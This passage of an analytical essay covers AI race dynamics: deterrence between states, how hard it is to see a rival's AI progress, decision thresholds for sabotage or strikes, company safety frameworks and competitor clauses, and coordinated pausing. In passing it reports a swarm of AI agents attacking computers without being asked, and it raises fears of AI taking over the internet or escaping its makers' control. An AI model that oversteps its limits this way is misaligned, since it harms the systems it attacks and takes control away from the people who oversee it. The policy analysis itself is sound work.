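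Official statements are weaker evidence, because a government can exaggerate its progress to impress people or understate it to avoid sabotage. CSIS suggests that China may have set a deliberately misleading target for its national computing network, ambitious enough to signal intent but not ambitious enough to provoke the strongest American response.

### What they mostly can't see

Satellite images don't show improvements in algorithms. If B's engineers found a training method that needed a tenth as much computing, 80,000 chips could do the work of 800,000, and the data centre would look the same as before. Something like this happened on a smaller scale in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained for much less than American companies were spending. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*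 (AI Frontiers, 2025) that R1 surprised senior American officials and many leading developers.

Outsiders also can't see how much AI research a company's own AI is doing, which they would need to know to tell whether the company had crossed Hendrycks's red line of fully automated research. The best public figures come from the companies. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were much better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that serves finished models to users (25%). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may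 have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures may overstate how much the agents improved.

It is already hard to distinguish AI that helps with research from AI that does it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for the model's successor. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" meant completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's.

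Even people inside a company may be unable to tell how much AI is speeding up its work on new models. METR worked for eleven weeks with Anthropic's cooperation, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, before estimating that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the answer ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff revealed little about the overall risk.

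Anthropic had also set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. A foreign spy agency would have to make the same judgement about a company that was trying to keep it out, possibly in less than eleven weeks.

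### Does deterrence fail if nobody can see clearly?

Arnold thinks the main weakness of MAIM is that a state threatening to sabotage dangerous projects has to recognise them in time. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing.

Arnold doubts that spies could solve the problem. A breakthrough could come faster than they can report it, and at least a dozen American companies are working on advanced models, many at several sites. A state may also spread false information about its progress. And B can't easily tell whether A's spies want to learn how far B's project has got or to steal it, so the spying may make a conflict more likely. He also thinks a suspected breakthrough could set off the reciprocal fear of attack that Schelling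 described.

He proposes agreeing on clear thresholds for action and monitoring more than chips and buildings. He would also track algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, which are the hardest for outsiders to see.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this risk, like that of premature attacks, to the race itself. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models, and it could reach that point with or without MAIM.

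They are right that MAIM did not create the secrecy. But Arnold asks whether a threat can work when the state making it can't tell if its rival has done the forbidden thing, and pointing out that other policies face the same secrecy doesn't answer that question. A better answer is that the threat needs only a reasonable chance of detection. Delaney thinks there is probably a workable middle ground between AI improving so fast that China misses the signs and so slowly that the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Delaney adds that following a rival's technical progress is much easier than predicting what it will lead to, so China might have excellent spies and still misjudge the danger.

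### How much should one warning sign change A's mind?

Suppose, to use invented figures, that A's analysts think 5% of runs like B's are dangerous. B's best researchers then suddenly stop publishing, which the analysts would expect in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. The chance that B's run is dangerous is now about 32%, though many people would put it at about 90%.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training runs are dangerous and that a warning sign appears in 45 of them. If the sign also appears in 95 of the 950 harmless runs, it appears in 140 runs altogether, of which only 45, or 32%, are dangerous. Most of the runs that show the sign are harmless because harmless runs are so much more common, even though each one is far less likely to show it.

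The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a similar problem on 26 September 1983, when a warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

A can learn more by looking for a second sign. If it is as reliable as the first and independent of it, finding it would raise the probability from 32% to 81%, and not finding it would return the probability to 5%. But independent signs are rare. A large chip purchase, a new substation and a row of cooling towers all mean that B has built a big data centre, so an analyst who has seen one of them learns little about danger from the other two. An intelligence report that lists ten signs may contain only two or three independent pieces of evidence.

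The result also depends heavily on A's starting estimate. After seeing the same sign, an analyst who began at 1% should end at about 8%, and one who began at 20% should end at 69%, so two analysts can agree completely about what they have seen and still disagree about whether to be frightened. B's known disposition to compete may be a reason to start higher. Doctors can learn from thousands of patients how often a test gives a false alarm, but nobody has a record of past runs that led to superintelligence, so A's 5%, 90% and 10% would all be guesses.

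### How likely must the danger be before A acts?

Whether A should act at 32% depends on the protective measure. Let *K* be what A loses by acting on a false alarm, and *L* what A saves by acting in time when the danger is real. If the probability of danger is *p*, then by acting A saves *pL* and loses (1 − *p*)*K* on average. Acting is better than doing nothing when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*K*, or equivalently when *p* > *K*/(*K* + *L*).

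The figures in this table are also invented. They are based on the assumptions that the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and that each measure would do the same harm whether or not the run is dangerous. *L* is therefore the harm the measure would avert on average, minus the harm it would cause. The strike would cause harm through a 30% chance of starting a war as bad as the disaster.

| Measure | Chance of averting the disaster | *K* | *L* | Act if *p* is above |
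|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening A's own systems | 20% | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Embargo on chips | 20% | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Covert sabotage | 25% | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| Missile strike | 50% | 300 | 200 | 60% |

On these figures, A should harden its systems even when the probability of danger is only 1%, before it has seen any sign. Once the sign raises the probability to 32%, A should also stop selling chips to B, but it should not sabotage the run or bomb the data centre. Bombing is the measure most likely to work, but it requires by far the strongest evidence because a mistake would do so much harm.

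A measure can pass the threshold and still be worse than another measure. With two independent signs and a probability of 81%, the strike would be better than doing nothing by 105 units on average, but the embargo would be better than doing nothing by 142. If A could choose only one, it should choose the embargo. A should also ask whether it has time to look for another sign, since at a probability of 32% the next one could rule a strike in or out.

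### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that A's choice doesn't affect how dangerous B is, but B will react. Suppose the embargo convinced a harmless B that A meant to keep it down, and so raised the chance that B would later start a dangerous project by 10 percentage points. That would add 100 units to the harm from a false alarm, raising *K* from 20 to 120 and the threshold from 10% to 40%. A 32% chance of danger would then no longer justify the embargo. A government that ignores B's reaction will therefore act too readily. Iraq's reaction to the bombing of its reactor in 1981 suggests that the harm from such reactions can be large.

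An indicator may also stop working soon after A announces it, because B may learn what A is looking for and hide it. If B kept its researchers publishing during a dangerous run, the sign might appear in only 40% of dangerous cases instead of 90%. Seeing the sign would then raise the probability that a run is dangerous to only about 17%, and A would miss 30 of the 50 dangerous runs in every 1,000 instead of 5.

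Like Vattel's formula, the rule is also easy to abuse by claiming that the feared harm is enormous, which raises *L*. Someone who feared human extinction might put the harm at 100,000 units. If everything else in the table stayed the same, the threshold for a strike would fall to 0.6%. A could then bomb B's data centre at a probability of 5%, without having seen any sign of danger.

Part of the mistake is to increase *L* without increasing *K*. A nuclear war could also kill most people alive and cut off future generations. If the war would be just as bad as the disaster, *K* rises in proportion and the threshold returns to 60%. If it would be only a tenth as bad, the threshold is 6%, and the single sign would be enough to justify a strike. So people who think that superintelligence could end humanity, and that humanity would recover from a nuclear war, can consider a strike on weak evidence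 without making an arithmetic error. But they need to defend both beliefs and the estimate that a strike would work half the time.

Another reason to distrust very low thresholds for violent measures is that nobody can reliably tell a danger of 0.6% from one of 0.06%, so a rule that depends on the difference leaves the decision to whoever is most frightened. A government could therefore set a minimum probability for strikes and keep it however large *L* became, much as criminal courts don't accept weaker proof just because a crime is especially terrible. A might then fail to prevent a real catastrophe whose probability was just under the minimum. That drawback is serious but smaller than it looks, because A could still take less drastic measures, and because B could otherwise use the same low threshold against A.

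### Should A announce its trigger?

A could publish its trigger, for example a run above a certain size. B would know what to avoid, and A's officials would have a rule to point to if a frightened president wanted to act sooner. But the rule could go out of date quickly, since a company like DeepSeek may do with a small run what used to take a large one. B could also approach the limit in small steps, which Delaney calls "salami-slicing". Anthropic's early warning threshold shows that a company can set a trigger in advance and still be unsure, months later, whether it has crossed it.

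The alternative is to leave red lines vague on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without exact red lines. They say that tax law, one of the few areas of law that avoids vague standards, is particularly fragile. They seem to mean that people can get around an exact rule more easily than a vague one. Vague red lines also let A ignore a false alarm without seeming to back down.

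But tax lawyers and their clients can go to court to find out what a rule means, while B would find out only when A attacked. A vague threat also gives B a reason to hide all its large runs, including the harmless ones, which would make the signs A relies on even less informative. And a vague line doesn't restrain A's own leaders, who can decide in a panic that B has crossed it.

The harm a false alarm would do is a sensible guide to which approach to use. If A would only question B's government or tighten its own security, a false alarm does little harm, so A can publish an exact trigger and follow it automatically. An automatic trigger for an attack, however, could commit A to a war over a run that is probably harmless. A would do better to leave that decision to people who can weigh all the evidence, but it could still say publicly what would not lead to an attack. A promise never to strike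 a run merely because of its size would give B something safe to do in the open, and A would give up very little by making it, since size alone is such poor evidence of danger.

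## What should an AI company do when its rivals are racing?

Several AI companies have already published triggers like those Country A might announce. The companies say what precautions they will take once their own models reach certain abilities, and some also say what they will do if a competitor is less careful.

Companies ought to find it easier than states to trust each other's promises, because they are subject to a common power, which Hobbes thought kings lacked. For example, a court can enforce a contract between OpenAI and Google. The law also forbids sabotage, but a company that fears its rivals can still tighten its security, test its models for longer, slow down, coordinate with them or ask governments for rules that bind everyone.

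Companies also know more about each other. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then left the industry and accused both of racing recklessly. Such a researcher may not pass on trade secrets, but has seen from the inside how careful two rivals are. This movement of people and ideas also makes a lead hard to keep.

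### What sets off a company's precautions

Most company triggers depend on what the company's own model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, has thresholds for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones, commit serious sabotage if entrusted with important work, or automate research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use similar lists. These thresholds don't depend on a rival's intentions. This makes sense because a company can test its own model, and a model that helps someone make a virus is dangerous even if every competitor is friendly.

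The threshold for automated research matters most in a race. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts it as crossed if the pace of progress has doubled, to two years' progress in one, AI seems to be a large part of the reason, and further acceleration is likely. If better methods and more chips normally made training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it about 81 times more effective, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

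*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, and had said a day earlier that its newest released model did not seem to have crossed the threshold. It makes sense to let a forecast set off a trigger, because by the time tests show that progress has sped up, the research responsible is already finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has kept much of the evidence from competitors and therefore from everyone else.

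Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It has promised to log and monitor all its critical AI development, look for ambitious new ways to protect its models from theft, test its models' behaviour more systematically and have an outsider review its risk reports. Whether it must also delay its work depends on its competitors.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The oldest promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

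OpenAI's promise to give way does depend on a rival's disposition, since it covers only safety-conscious rivals. OpenAI alone decides which rivals qualify, and it has never acted on the promise. The promise also applies only if the rival is likely to finish before OpenAI does. When two companies are almost level, each can believe that it will be first, so neither has to give way. The promise is meant to prevent a desperate finish, but this makes it weakest in a close race, where the danger is greatest in many race models.

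The later frameworks offer rivals less than the charter does. The table compares them with the charter, using the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. For Anthropic, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

| Promise | When it applies | Evidence needed | Effect on precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
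| OpenAI's charter | A careful rival is about to build AGI first | Typically, better-than-even odds within two years | Tightens them: OpenAI stops competing and helps |
| OpenAI's framework | A rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | May loosen them |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Other developers have not adopted similar protocols | No standard given | May loosen them |
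| Anthropic, when it leads | Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors | Tightens them: Anthropic delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic, when its rivals are careful | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | Strong evidence about all of them | Tightens them: Anthropic matches or exceeds their precautions, delaying if necessary |
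| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Tightens them somewhat, with no promise to delay |

If rivals race carelessly, OpenAI may lower its safeguards and Google DeepMind may not adopt all of its own. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it is well ahead. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations, but that doesn't commit it to pause under any specific condition.

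OpenAI and Anthropic also treat missing evidence about rivals differently. OpenAI must keep its precautions unless it has evidence that allows it to loosen them, whereas Anthropic may carry on unless it has evidence that requires it to delay. This difference may matter more in practice than anything else in the table, because companies usually can't see one another's unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions hold.

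OpenAI would also have to judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival it was responding to. Anthropic has a comparable procedure for going ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models pose the same risk anyway. It must explain how its precautions compare with competitors', what good the model will do, and how it has pressed for regulation. If the risk from other companies' models plays a major part in the decision, approval must come from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

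None of these frameworks allows a company to loosen its restrictions just because a competitor wants to win. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closest. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. That was a demanding standard, because a bad actor also had to be behaving in a way that was about to cause a disaster. By October 2024 the standard was lower, and a competitor only had to be about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

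### Does a careful company that falls behind protect anyone?

Anthropic defends its clauses by arguing that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful company would lose its ability to study the most advanced models, and governments and other companies would have less reason to listen to it. Its caution might then leave the world slightly more dangerous.

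The argument for loosening safeguards is stronger for some dangers than for others, and it is strongest for a danger like biological weapons. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and one of the models will help anybody make such a weapon. Terrorists will use that one, so the safeguards on the other two prevent very little. A company that spends six months improving its safeguards does nothing for the public except set a good example.

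Rivals' carelessness is a much worse reason to drop safeguards when the danger is loss of control, because each company's system can escape whatever the others do. Suppose each of three companies creates a 2% chance of catastrophe with full safeguards and 4% without, and that the chances roughly add up. If two companies drop their safeguards, the third can still hold the total at 10% instead of 12% by keeping its own. Each might decide that its own two percentage points would add little to the risk the others had already created, but if all three reasoned this way, the total would rise from 6% to 12%.

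The main objection to such clauses is that each company can cite the others to justify using them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should commit to restraint if Anthropic can't. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. If that is right, a clause that lets a company respond to competitive pressure will be in use most of the time.

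OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival is a partial answer. If every company adopted it and measured protection the same way, no two could use each other as an excuse, since each would have to be the more careful of the two. They could still all point to the same careless competitor and settle just above its standard. But companies don't measure protection the same way, and they tend to think well of their own safeguards, so two rivals could each sincerely believe the other was the careless one. An outside body that compared their safeguards would make the condition much harder to abuse.

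Competitor clauses may also affect the law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. A company with a competitor clause in its framework could therefore loosen its safeguards without breaking the law.

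### What competition has already changed

The clearest public case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise, which required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures those models needed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

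People have since argued about how firm the promise had ever been. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter quotes an earlier description of such commitments, which said that a company would delay if its safeguards weren't ready in time. The commenter thinks it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for when other companies weren't delaying. But the same description warned that responsible companies might keep their commitments while others ignored them, and Anthropic's own policy had allowed for lower safeguards in that situation since 2024. The promise Anthropic removed therefore already had an exception. It still matters that Anthropic removed the promise before any rival had caused the harm that the exception was meant for. Its current policy says that the situation in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead "has not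 yet arisen".

Competition has also affected testing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. *The Washington Post* reported that the staff had about a week for the tests and that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. According to the *Journal*, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful.

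Both accounts rely on unnamed employees, and a short test may still be a good one. But if they are right, OpenAI hurried because Google was about to show its products, not because Google had done or built anything dangerous. In that case, a rival's ordinary readiness to compete was enough for OpenAI to reduce its precautions, even though no framework had a clause allowing that.

### Slowing down alone

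On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. The decision seemed to contradict Anthropic's reasoning in February. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. More than 100 technical staff will move from making models more capable to projects that include alignment work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

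Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. This wait is short, but it comes when a company could start using a small lead to build a larger one.

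Amodei described these steps as voluntary, and Anthropic's competitor clauses probably didn't require them. The company says it has met its threshold for automated research, but for the clauses to apply, it would also need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. OpenAI's reported progress in automating its own research would make that hard to show.

Anthropic's delay is evidence that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, and it is a counterexample to some executives' claim that any unilateral restraint is impossible. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors didn't seem to mind. But one day's trading proves little, and investors might react differently to a six-month delay. Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests that restraint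 is easier for a leader than for a company that is trying to catch up.

A delay that a company can end whenever it likes is less useful to its rivals than a promise. OpenAI can't plan to hold back in February just because Anthropic held back in December. When Anthropic changed its policy in February, it kept the freedom to slow down, and has used it, but it gave up a commitment that might have helped others slow down too.

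### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett tried to solve this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). They proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all study the danger and resume work only once they had adequate safeguards.

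The trigger for coordinated pausing is again a capability, not anyone's intentions. Its main attraction is that a company loses less ground by admitting it has found something alarming in its own model. When each company follows its own rule, the one that tests most thoroughly is the most likely to have to stop, while careless competitors overtake it. Coordinated pausing removes much of that penalty, although a company that doesn't want to stop could still avoid tests it might fail. A developer outside the scheme, perhaps in another country, would also gain every time the members paused.

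Alaga and Schuett described four ways AI companies could coordinate a pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and give it the power to make them pause, or be required to pause by law. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea was promising but warned that antitrust law, which protects competition, could be an obstacle.

An agreement among competitors to delay their products looks very much like a cartel. America's Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good motives are not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, holding in effect that a group may not decide for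 itself that competition is bad for the public. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to postpone their next models because racing is dangerous, a court might well strike down the agreement on the same grounds rather than enforce it.

Antitrust regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of rivals that coordinate the pace of a technology. In 1969 the US government accused the country's carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back equipment that would have reduced air pollution, so that they could avoid the expense of making their cars cleaner. The companies settled. A general antitrust exemption for AI companies that want to slow down together could protect a similar arrangement, especially if they also agreed to slow down work on safety.

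Antitrust law allows some coordination. A company may pause on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. Companies can often set safety standards together if they don't use them to fix prices or shut out competitors, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. American law also generally protects competitors who lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition. AI companies may therefore be free to jointly ask Congress for a law requiring them to slow down, even if antitrust law prevents them from agreeing privately to do so.

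### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, takes roughly this approach. He wrote the essay in September because AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He used to think a pause would be pointless because early models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones.

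His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some of this would be "legally challenging". Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Outside evaluators matter to nearly every clause in the table, because "strong evidence" about a competitor is hard to get without them.

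*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason depends on what China would do during a pause. Specialists disagree about this, and he is no better placed to know than they are. The argument does not count against a shorter delay by a company or country that is well ahead.

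Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees that commercial competition is making the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and a speed limit might help it stay ahead. That is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but not to reject the idea of limits. Karpf also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal. That would be strange if it helped only Anthropic, though their praise doesn't commit them to anything.

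The US government has so far mostly left AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under such an accord, a signatory that thinks its competitors are cheating has no regulator to complain to, so it may cheat too.

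### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Employees are best placed to know whether a company is keeping its promises, and they can take their skills to a rival. Amodei relies on this in his "Race to the Top" strategy, in which one company's good practices oblige others to copy them. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own recruits, but it is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

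Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in an open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He wrote that for years he had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. His experience is a warning to anyone who feels sure that they do more good by staying, since their salary, colleagues and interesting problems also give them reasons to stay.

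If the most cautious employees leave, the company keeps racing with fewer people who will insist on another week of tests or report a broken promise. One person who resigns is also easy to replace. Many resignations at once would slow a company down and damage its reputation with recruits, which is Amodei's mechanism working in reverse. But they would slow only the companies whose staff cared enough to leave, and the least careful competitor might lose nobody.

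People who can find work checking on the companies from outside face a less stark choice. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which within weeks was assessing Anthropic with access to confidential evidence. An outside evaluator has no stake in the company's next launch and can compare several rivals by the same standard. But the evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show, and until a law requires access, the company can withdraw its agreement.

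## Which protective measures reassure a rival, and which alarm it?

Countries A and B can't send outside evaluators into each other's AI laboratories, so each judges the other largely by its protective measures. Before taking a measure, A should ask whether the measure would protect A if B were hostile, and whether it would threaten B if B were only afraid.

| Measure | If B is hostile | If B is only afraid |
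|---|---|---|
| Defending power grids and hospitals | Limits the damage B can do | Threatens B very little |
| Building spare AI sites in the open | Makes sabotage less useful to B | Takes away B's means of stopping A |
| Hiding AI sites | Makes them harder to hit | Leaves B to imagine the worst |
| Giving notice of large training runs | Protects little by itself | Reassures B |
| Postponing a training run | May cost A its lead | Reassures B if B can check |
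| Withholding chips | Slows B down | Suggests that A means to keep B weak |
| Sabotage or missiles | May delay B, or start a war | Confirms B's fears |

A measure that alarms a harmless B makes a false alarm more costly, so A needs stronger evidence before taking it.

### What an aggressor would not fake

B will discount any reassuring step that A would also take if it were planning an attack. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that states can build trust through costly signals, which are steps that a peaceful state will take but an aggressor would be unwilling to take. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union could defend itself without those tanks but would have needed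 them to invade Western Europe.

Even a large sacrifice won't reassure a rival if someone with aggressive aims would make it too. Suppose A leads in AI and wants to persuade B not to attack its data centres. Being left alone is worth 20 units to a peaceful A but 40 to an aggressive A, which hopes to dominate B later. If a gesture meant giving up 10 units, both would make it, so B would learn nothing. If it meant giving up 30, only the aggressive A would make it. To reassure B, a step must take less than 20 units from a peaceful A and more than 40 from an aggressive A, so A has to give up something useful mainly for aggression.

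*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. A state can't show that it is peaceful by taking on an expense it will bear whatever it does later, because an aggressor on its way to AI dominance has even more reason than a peaceful state to avoid a war in the meantime.

AI is harder to give up than tanks because a general model is useful for almost everything. A could instead give up the means of escaping nuclear retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory without missile defences, a concession that would have badly undermined any plan for a first strike. A promise not to use AI to hunt B's missile submarines would serve the same purpose, though B would find that promise much harder to check than a ban on large radars and missile launchers.

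### Resilience, or being able to wait

A can also make B's success less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry better able to keep working through an attack and recover from it, and should develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

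In the 1950s, much of the American nuclear bomber force was on a small number of bases, where a surprise attack could have destroyed it, so a president who received a warning would have felt great pressure to act at once. Missiles in submarines could survive an attack, so later presidents had time to find out whether a warning was real.

Resilience would let A wait for better evidence in the same way. Suppose B's run will cause a disaster that would do A 1,000 units of harm, and a missile strike has a 50% chance of averting it but does 300 units of harm on average. The strike would avert 500 units of harm on average, for a net benefit of 200. If better defences halved the harm from the disaster, the strike would avert only 250 units and still do 300, so A should not strike even if it were certain that the run was dangerous.

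Most resilience measures don't threaten anyone. Software with fewer flaws and backup power for hospitals would protect A against B, terrorists and an AI that had escaped its makers' control. Weapons that counter B's weapons, such as a missile shield, are the exception because they could also free A to attack. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI, which may make it easier to persuade politicians who want to win to support resilience measures.

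Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", centres on resilience. It also calls for the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and for the United States to improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets nuclear deterrence backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being able to stop each other's projects.

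Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance gives one country mastery. This is less certain now than when Mazarr wrote, because there is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, although doubling the pace is still far from a sudden leap.

Promising not to attack is easy, but A's promise is more believable when its rival is resilient, because A has little reason to launch an attack that would fail. Mazarr also recommends hiding parts of the AI industry, which is harder to justify. If China did the same, American analysts would know less about Chinese AI when Mazarr wants them to know more. Building spare sites openly would give much of the same protection without making either side guess what the other has.

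### Can the leader promise not to abuse its lead?

B may fear what A will do after winning the race more than it fears an attack today. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. This restraint, as they call it, would limit only how the United States used its AI, so it could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

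Such a promise has to hold through a huge increase in American power, which is the commitment problem again, and even if a president changes their mind or is replaced. The simplest way to make it credible is to make it publicly, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But this would deter an aggressor only if the damage were at least as large as the gain from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a country that no longer depended on others would have little need of a good reputation.

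Patell and Guest therefore consider several stronger measures. The last three in the table are speculative, and they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI models | Developers train models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Training is unreliable, and anyone with the model file can cheaply undo it |
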